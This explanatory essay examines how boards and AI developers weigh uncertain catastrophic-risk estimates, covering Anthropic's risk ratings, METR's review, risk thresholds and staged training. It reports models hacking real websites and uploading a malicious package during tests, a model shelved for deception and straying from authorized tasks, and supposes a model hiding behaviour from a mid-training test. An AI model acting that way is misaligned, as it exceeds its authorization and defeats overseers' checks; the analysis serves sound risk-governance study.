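Anthropic attributed the move from "very low" to "low" to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Mowshowitz mentions three cases in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites during tests. Anthropic noticed them only when it reviewed old records after similar incidents at OpenAI. In its assessment of such incidents, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

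Anthropic also cited increased uncertainty. It said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but chose the higher rating as a precaution. The change from "very low" to "low" therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone at the company raised their estimate. A developer could use "low" to mean either "we still think it is 0.1%, but we could more easily be wrong" or "we now think it is 1%". Reporting Lohn's three numbers would distinguish the two.

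If a step on Anthropic's scale means a factor of ten, the incidents justify a step only if they are about ten times as likely in a world where misalignment leads to catastrophe as in one where it doesn't. They might be, since models that attack real systems while insisting that nothing is real are certainly more worrying than models that don't. But a reader who knows only the two words cannot tell whether Anthropic considers the incidents strong or weak evidence.

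In the same report, Anthropic corrected its February rating of the risk that its models would help people make known types of chemical and biological weapons. It had rated that risk "very low but not negligible", but in August it decided that the February risk had been "low". Between the two ratings, a gap in the safeguards had come to light. Filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

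The February rating therefore relied on a wrong belief about the company's own safeguards. Ord and colleagues wanted people to allow for this kind of error, which Anthropic made about something it could have checked directly. A board should expect at least as many mistakes in the parts of an argument that nobody can check.

### Agreeing with a rating but not with the argument

Anthropic has asked outsiders to review some of its assessments. For the pilot, it showed METR and an internal team the passages it had removed from the public version (Anthropic, 2025). Both accepted the overall rating but doubted parts of the argument for it, and Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with their comments.

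METR was more critical in a later review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), which concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as "very low". Anthropic had given that rating in February without the "not negligible" it attached to sabotage, which made it the most reassuring of the report's four ratings. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one on the text it originally received and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, and the criticism stood in the updated version.

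Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of similar staff would answer differently. Their answers were also not independent, because they worked with the same models and presumably saw much of the same internal evidence.

METR's verdict on the argument is compatible with a very low risk. A board's conclusion should depend on what it believed beforehand. If it started at 1% and was relying on Anthropic's argument to lower its estimate to 0.1%, it should stay near 1%. If it already had other good reasons to believe 0.1%, it has little reason to change its estimate.

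The reviewers' agreement on the pilot also deserves some caution, because people can agree on a phrase while meaning different probabilities by it, as Kent's analysts did. Anthropic could write "very low" while thinking of 1%, and METR could accept it while thinking of 0.01%, without either noticing the hundredfold difference.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic on both points. He rejects several steps of the August argument and would be inclined to call the risk "medium", although he still thinks catastrophic harm is unlikely in the near term. Reading the report slightly lowered his confidence that the risk was low, because he assumed Anthropic had presented its best arguments and he had expected them to be stronger.

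Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, outside reviewers should comment separately on whether a report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and which key claims they dispute. But Anthropic must commission a full review only when a report both covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated research and omits from its public version information that readers need to judge the risk. A trust that helps oversee the company can also request a full review, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

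### A numerical claim about the risk to come

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, responded to the April update by writing that Anthropic had no achievable path to keeping the total existential risk it imposes below 2%. He counted a path as achievable if it was more than 10% likely to work, and he defined risk as what a reasonable evaluator would estimate in advance. He assumed that Anthropic would succeed in its aim of being a leading company that builds powerful AI within about five years.

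Greenblatt thinks Anthropic will probably avoid causing a catastrophe, but he puts the probability that the company will run a risk of 2% or more along the way at 90% or higher. Together, these figures imply an average risk of at least 1.8%.

Greenblatt could be right about the total risk even if Anthropic is right to call the risk from one model "very low". Suppose Anthropic trains ten generations in five years, with a total risk of 2%. If each generation is 1.7 times as dangerous as the one before, the first carries a risk of about 0.007% and the tenth about 0.8%.

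The dispute arose because Anthropic's original update said it saw an achievable path to keeping risks low, which seemed to be a promise about future models. Greenblatt replied that, as he understood it, many Anthropic employees did not believe this. Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic changed the passage to say that it saw a path to significant improvement on the types of misalignment it had already found in Mythos Preview. It explained that it had never meant the original wording to cover all future risks.

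Greenblatt's 2% is a personal judgment and has the weaknesses of one, but it is easier to dispute than a word like "low". Readers who disagree with it can say by how much, and they can also calculate what it implies for a single model.

### A model withheld without a number

OpenAI has made a more drastic decision without publishing any probability. In August 2026 it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

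A standard for test results is easier to check than a claim that risk is "low" or 0.1%, because other people can rerun the tests. But meeting the standard does not show how dangerous a model is. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, readers could reasonably infer that it met the standards its predecessor had missed, but not whether its risk of causing a catastrophe was 0.1% or 1%.

### Questions to put to any such statement

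- What event does the rating cover, and has the developer changed the definition since its last statement?
- Does "low" describe the chance that the model does something dangerous, the chance that a catastrophe follows, or the expected harm?
- Which models and which period does the rating cover, and does it include harm that comes about through later models?
- Is it the total risk, or only what this developer adds to the risk from its competitors?
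- What is the highest probability at which the people who chose the word would still have used it? If they won't give one, how far apart were their private estimates?
- If the developer built the rating from parts, which parts would fail together, and which did it leave unrated?
- Which safeguards does the rating assume, and who has checked that they are running everywhere they should be?
- What result would have led the developer to choose a different word, and did it say so before it ran the tests?
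- Have outsiders read the full argument, and did they endorse the rating, the reasoning or both?

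## Deciding whether to train when the estimates straddle the limit

A board that has set its limit at a 0.5% chance of catastrophe may question its advisers carefully and still have one estimate of 0.1% and another of 1%. Before it votes, it should examine the limit and the benefit of training the model, both of which it has so far taken for granted.

### Limits in other industries

Risk managers call a limit like the board's a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. In nuclear power and aviation, a government agency typically sets the limit and the company has to prove that it complies (Behrens and Özcan, *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*).

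Numerical limits for AI are mostly still proposals. The example in the last row of this table comes from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The figures for bridges and air pollution come from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation.

| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
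| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
| Dutch flood protection | Death of a given resident in a flood | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| US bridges | Structural failure | About 1 in 4,300 over 75 years |
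| US air pollution | Cancer in a member of the general public | 1 in 1 million over a lifetime |
| AI (proposed example) | A language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | 1 in 10 per year |

Risk limits are comparable only when they are in the same units. An aircraft that flew non-stop for 75 years at aviation's limit would have a 0.066% chance of a catastrophic failure, nearly three times the figure for a bridge, even though aviation's limit looks over 200,000 times as strict before the units are matched.

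The board can convert its own 0.5% limit in the same way. A catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, so a 0.5% chance of one gives the average person at least a 0.05% chance of dying. With two generations a year, that is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the risk British regulators call unacceptable for a nuclear plant. Even the lower adviser's estimate of 0.1% works out to twice the British limit. A board that adopted the British limit would therefore refuse to train, no matter which adviser was right.

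Other industries don't share a single limit that the board could copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable levels from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Some regulators are also much stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people is 1 in 100,000 a year, divided by *N*<sup>2</sup>. Nobody intended this formula for an accident that kills 800 million people, but it would set the limit at about 1 in 640 billion billion a year.

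The limit also has to match the range of dangers it covers. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A board that applied its 0.5% limit separately to pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI would accept a total risk of up to about 1.5%.

### Should a number decide?

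Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A threshold applies to the harm itself rather than a proxy, and lets a company compare very different dangers in the same units. It also commits the company to a limit in advance, so the company can't decide that a 1% risk is acceptable after seeing an estimate of 1%.

But the same commitment gives the company a reason to lower the estimate. When advisers' estimates differ by a factor of ten, the company can rely on the lower one without falsifying anything. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. They consider unreliable estimates the main weakness of thresholds, and recommend that for now a threshold inform a decision but not determine it.

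Experts are divided on what to do when the estimates straddle the limit. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 |
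| A lack of reliable estimates makes risk thresholds hard to use | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should not work as strict rules, because estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

A mean of zero could reflect two opposed camps or widespread indifference. The survey also assumed that thresholds are worth having, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge. The experts favoured checking a model against thresholds before deployment (1.46) much more than before training (0.46), which is when the board has to vote.

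Neither the EU AI Act nor California's Senate Bill 53 sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, taking account of their severity and probability. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk.

Company policies don't set a probability limit either. By late 2025 twelve developers had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and most leading ones rely on what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one such policy 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because it had no criteria for accepting risk from misaligned models. Anthropic rates its overall risks in words. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured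 safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI admits that it is hard to make these safety arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

### The break-even probability

If the board thinks each adviser equally likely to be right, the risk is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 1% = 0.55%

If the board gives the two advisers equal weight, its average estimate is 0.55%, and the 1% figure accounts for 91% of that. To get below its 0.5% limit, the board would have to think the adviser who says 1% is less than 44% likely to be right. That requires evidence of only 1.25 to 1 in favour of the other adviser, but a record without catastrophes would take 25 generations to supply it alone.

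The 0.5% limit itself needs a justification. Let *B* be the benefit of training if no catastrophe follows, *C* the cost of a catastrophe, and *p* the risk that training adds. Training does more good than harm on average if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *C*

The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

*p*\* = *B* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose the board measures harms and benefits in lives and sets *C* at 800 million, the smallest toll that counts as a catastrophe. The table shows what the board should do for benefits of different sizes.

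| Benefit of training | Break-even | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 0.55% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 lives | 0.05% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 4 million lives | 0.50% | Train | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5 million lives | 0.62% | Train | Train | Refuse |
| 20 million lives | 2.4% | Train | Train | Train |

The advisers' disagreement changes the right choice only if the benefit is between about 0.8 million and 8 million lives. Below that range, the board should refuse to train even if the risk is 0.1%, and above it, the board should train even if the risk is 1%.

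The same sums give the value of finding out who is right. With a benefit of 4 million lives, a board that can't tell which adviser is right should refuse, and gains nothing. If it could learn the truth first, it would train in the half of cases where the risk is 0.1%, for an average gain of about 1.6 million lives. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 40% of the model's benefit, through delay or testing, to settle the question. With a benefit of 400,000 or 20 million lives, settling it would be worth nothing, because the answer wouldn't change the vote.

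Nobody knows *B* to within a factor of ten either. It should include only this model's gain over the models the world would otherwise have, which may be small if a rival is about to release something similar. *C* depends on moral views as well as facts. If the catastrophe is extinction and the board counts the people who would never be born, *C* could be a thousand times larger, and a model worth 4 million lives would break even at 0.0005%. A board that counts future people can also claim a larger *B* if it thinks the model would improve the long-term future.

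The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to make $20 billion from the model and would lose all of its worth in a catastrophe. If it considers only its own money, it breaks even at a 2% chance of catastrophe, so by either adviser's estimate, it should train. But most of the damage would fall on people outside the company, which is why Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limit.

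### Four ways to decide

People who maximize expected value would average the estimates, weighting each by how likely they think it is to be right. A board that gave 0.1% and 1% equal weight would act as if the risk were known to be 0.55%. This approach lets the board decide without knowing which estimate is correct.

But one very worried adviser can dominate the average, as on the panel of five, and the board has no reliable way to decide how much weight that adviser deserves. Averages are also less reassuring when the risk is extinction, because humanity could not recover from it the way an insurer can offset a bad year with good ones.

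Because of that asymmetry, a precautionary board would put the burden of proof on the developer. It would refuse unless the company showed that the risk was below 0.5%, and an unresolved dispute between two good advisers would mean the company had not shown this. A milder version adds a margin of safety. If estimates like these might be ten times too low, the board could require an estimate below 0.05%, which neither adviser gives.

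Aircraft makers can meet a burden of proof because they can test components and learn from millions of flights. An AI developer that relied on its track record would need about 600 generations without a catastrophe to show that the risk is below 0.5%. A standard that nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and a ban has drawbacks that a rule about proof leaves out. For example, it could block a model that would mainly help to detect new diseases or repair insecure software. Supporters of precaution can argue openly that a ban is better than the risk, but then they have to compare the two, as the break-even calculation does.

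A third group holds that a risk nobody can measure should not block measurable benefits. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, gives some support to the claim that the risk can't be measured. He treats risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, and complains that people who warn of extinction name the hazard only as "AI", which is too vague to assess. He also asks which outcomes count as "similarly bad", and points out that many people consider more mundane harms far more likely.

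Benthall is right that a board should not act on an undefined danger, but this board's template defines the event. A risk doesn't become small because it is hard to measure, and leaving it out of the decision has the same effect as setting it to zero. The benefits of a model that nobody has trained, such as a promised cure, are also forecasts, so if the board rejects the advisers' 1% as speculation, it should be equally suspicious of those benefits.

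Others stress that delay also has risks. People die of diseases that a better model might help to cure, and a less careful competitor may take the lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks, though it also supports limits on how far AI outstrips people.

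The board can include delay in its calculation. Suppose that waiting a year causes a million deaths and halves the risk from the model. Halving the risk saves 4 million expected lives if the risk is 1%, 400,000 if it is 0.1%, and 2.2 million at the average of 0.55%. The board should therefore wait if it uses 1% or the average, but not if it uses 0.1%. If the company would learn nothing during the year, waiting would cause those deaths without reducing the risk.

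Every competitor can make the argument about competitors, which weakens it. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. As a remedy, OpenAI proposes shared rules that would require developers to show at each new threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

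### Comparing the new model with the last one

Because absolute risk is so hard to estimate, a developer may prefer to ask whether a new model is much more dangerous than an existing one. People tend to rank dangers more consistently than they put numbers on them, which gives this approach some support. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

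That principle keeps risk from rising. AI developers often allow a small increase instead, and they measure it from different starting points, such as their own last model or a competitor's. Suppose the first model carries a risk of 0.1%, and each generation is 30% more dangerous than the one before.

| Generations after the first model | Risk compared with the first model | Risk of catastrophe |
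|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 times | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.2 times | 0.22% |
| 6 | 4.8 times | 0.48% |
| 7 | 6.3 times | 0.63% |
| 10 | 13.8 times | 1.4% |

The first step adds only 0.03 percentage points, too little for any adviser to notice. A board that asked each time whether the new model was "much worse than the last" could answer no ten times in a row, even though it would pass its own limit at the seventh step. If their risks were independent, the ten new generations together would carry a 5.4% chance of catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

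Competition can produce the same drift. If two companies each allow themselves 10% more risk than the other's latest model, the risk is 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

It would help to compare every model with the same earlier one. A rule that no model may be more than twice as dangerous as the one from January 2027 would stop this series at its third step. The advisers would still have to judge a ratio, but the small steps could no longer add up unnoticed. But the rule can't show whether the first model was safe enough, and doubling a 1% risk adds ten times as much risk as doubling a 0.1% risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to state any increase in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

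### Limits on what a model can do

Developers can measure capabilities much more reliably than risks, so Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now and using risk thresholds to help set them. Campos and colleagues describe how this would work. Experts agree on an acceptable risk, estimate how dangerous a model with a given test score would be, and then work out how effective its safeguards must be.

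The tenfold disagreement reappears at the second step. If a model that reaches a certain score would carry a 1% risk without safeguards, the safeguards have to prevent half of the catastrophes to meet the 0.5% limit. If the risk without safeguards is 10%, they have to prevent 95%. So two experts can agree on the score and on every test of the safeguards, and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough.

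In September 2026 Astra became the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Crossing the threshold required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards but not to abandon the model, so somebody still had to judge whether the stronger safeguards were enough.

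A company that can rewrite its safety rules while a model is approaching a threshold could also raise the threshold so that the model stays below it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its safety framework in August, as Astra approached the critical level. The changes came with new monitoring that had a computing overhead of about 20%, so they did not simply relax the rules.

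### Training in stages

The board could approve only the first part of the run, test the partly trained model, and vote again. Campos and colleagues recommend preparing the risk assessment before the final training run and halting development if the safeguards fall short.

Suppose the board thinks its two advisers are equally likely to be right, and plans a test halfway through training that would raise an alarm in 90% of cases if the 1% adviser is right and in 10% if the 0.1% adviser is right. An alarm would raise the board's estimate of the risk from 0.55% to 0.91%, and a clean result would lower it to 0.19%. The board would know what to do in either case, even if the advisers' own estimates still fell on opposite sides of the limit.

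A halfway test would tell the company less if the model could recognize it. If the model hid its behaviour often enough to cut the alarm rate from 90% to 50% in the more dangerous case, a clean result would lower the estimate only to 0.42%. The test also does nothing about harm that happens before it or abilities that appear after it. By the time of the test, the company will have spent a lot of money and its managers will want a reason to continue, so the board should decide before training starts which results would stop the run.

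OpenAI's guidelines deal with some of these problems. According to 卜's report for a Chinese news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team has to write a dissent looking for flaws in the safety argument. Several senior leaders then review it, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert, training pauses automatically.

A developer can stop training in response to observable events, without first establishing whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it paused training of its latest model after a growing number of reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

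If each of three leaders can veto a run that they think is riskier than 0.5%, the decision depends on the highest of their estimates instead of the average. This protects the company when the majority wrongly dismisses a warning, but it also lets one badly calibrated person block every run.

### Outside review

AI developers mostly arrange their own safety reviews, whereas in aviation and nuclear power, government inspectors check companies' safety claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

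Reviewers have no special ability to tell 0.1% from 1%, but they can find mistakes in a risk assessment, as METR did when it reviewed one of Anthropic's. Suppose the company's argument gives a risk of 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk would be 5% if it did. The overall risk is then 0.59%, which is above the board's limit. If reviewers who would catch four out of five such flaws find none, the overall risk falls to about 0.21%.

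Reviewers who rely on the company's own tests and share its assumptions might catch only one flaw in five. If they found no flaws, the total would fall to 0.50%, which is still at the limit. The board would therefore learn more from reviewers who can run their own tests and have a record of disagreeing with developers than from a second team that reads the same documents.
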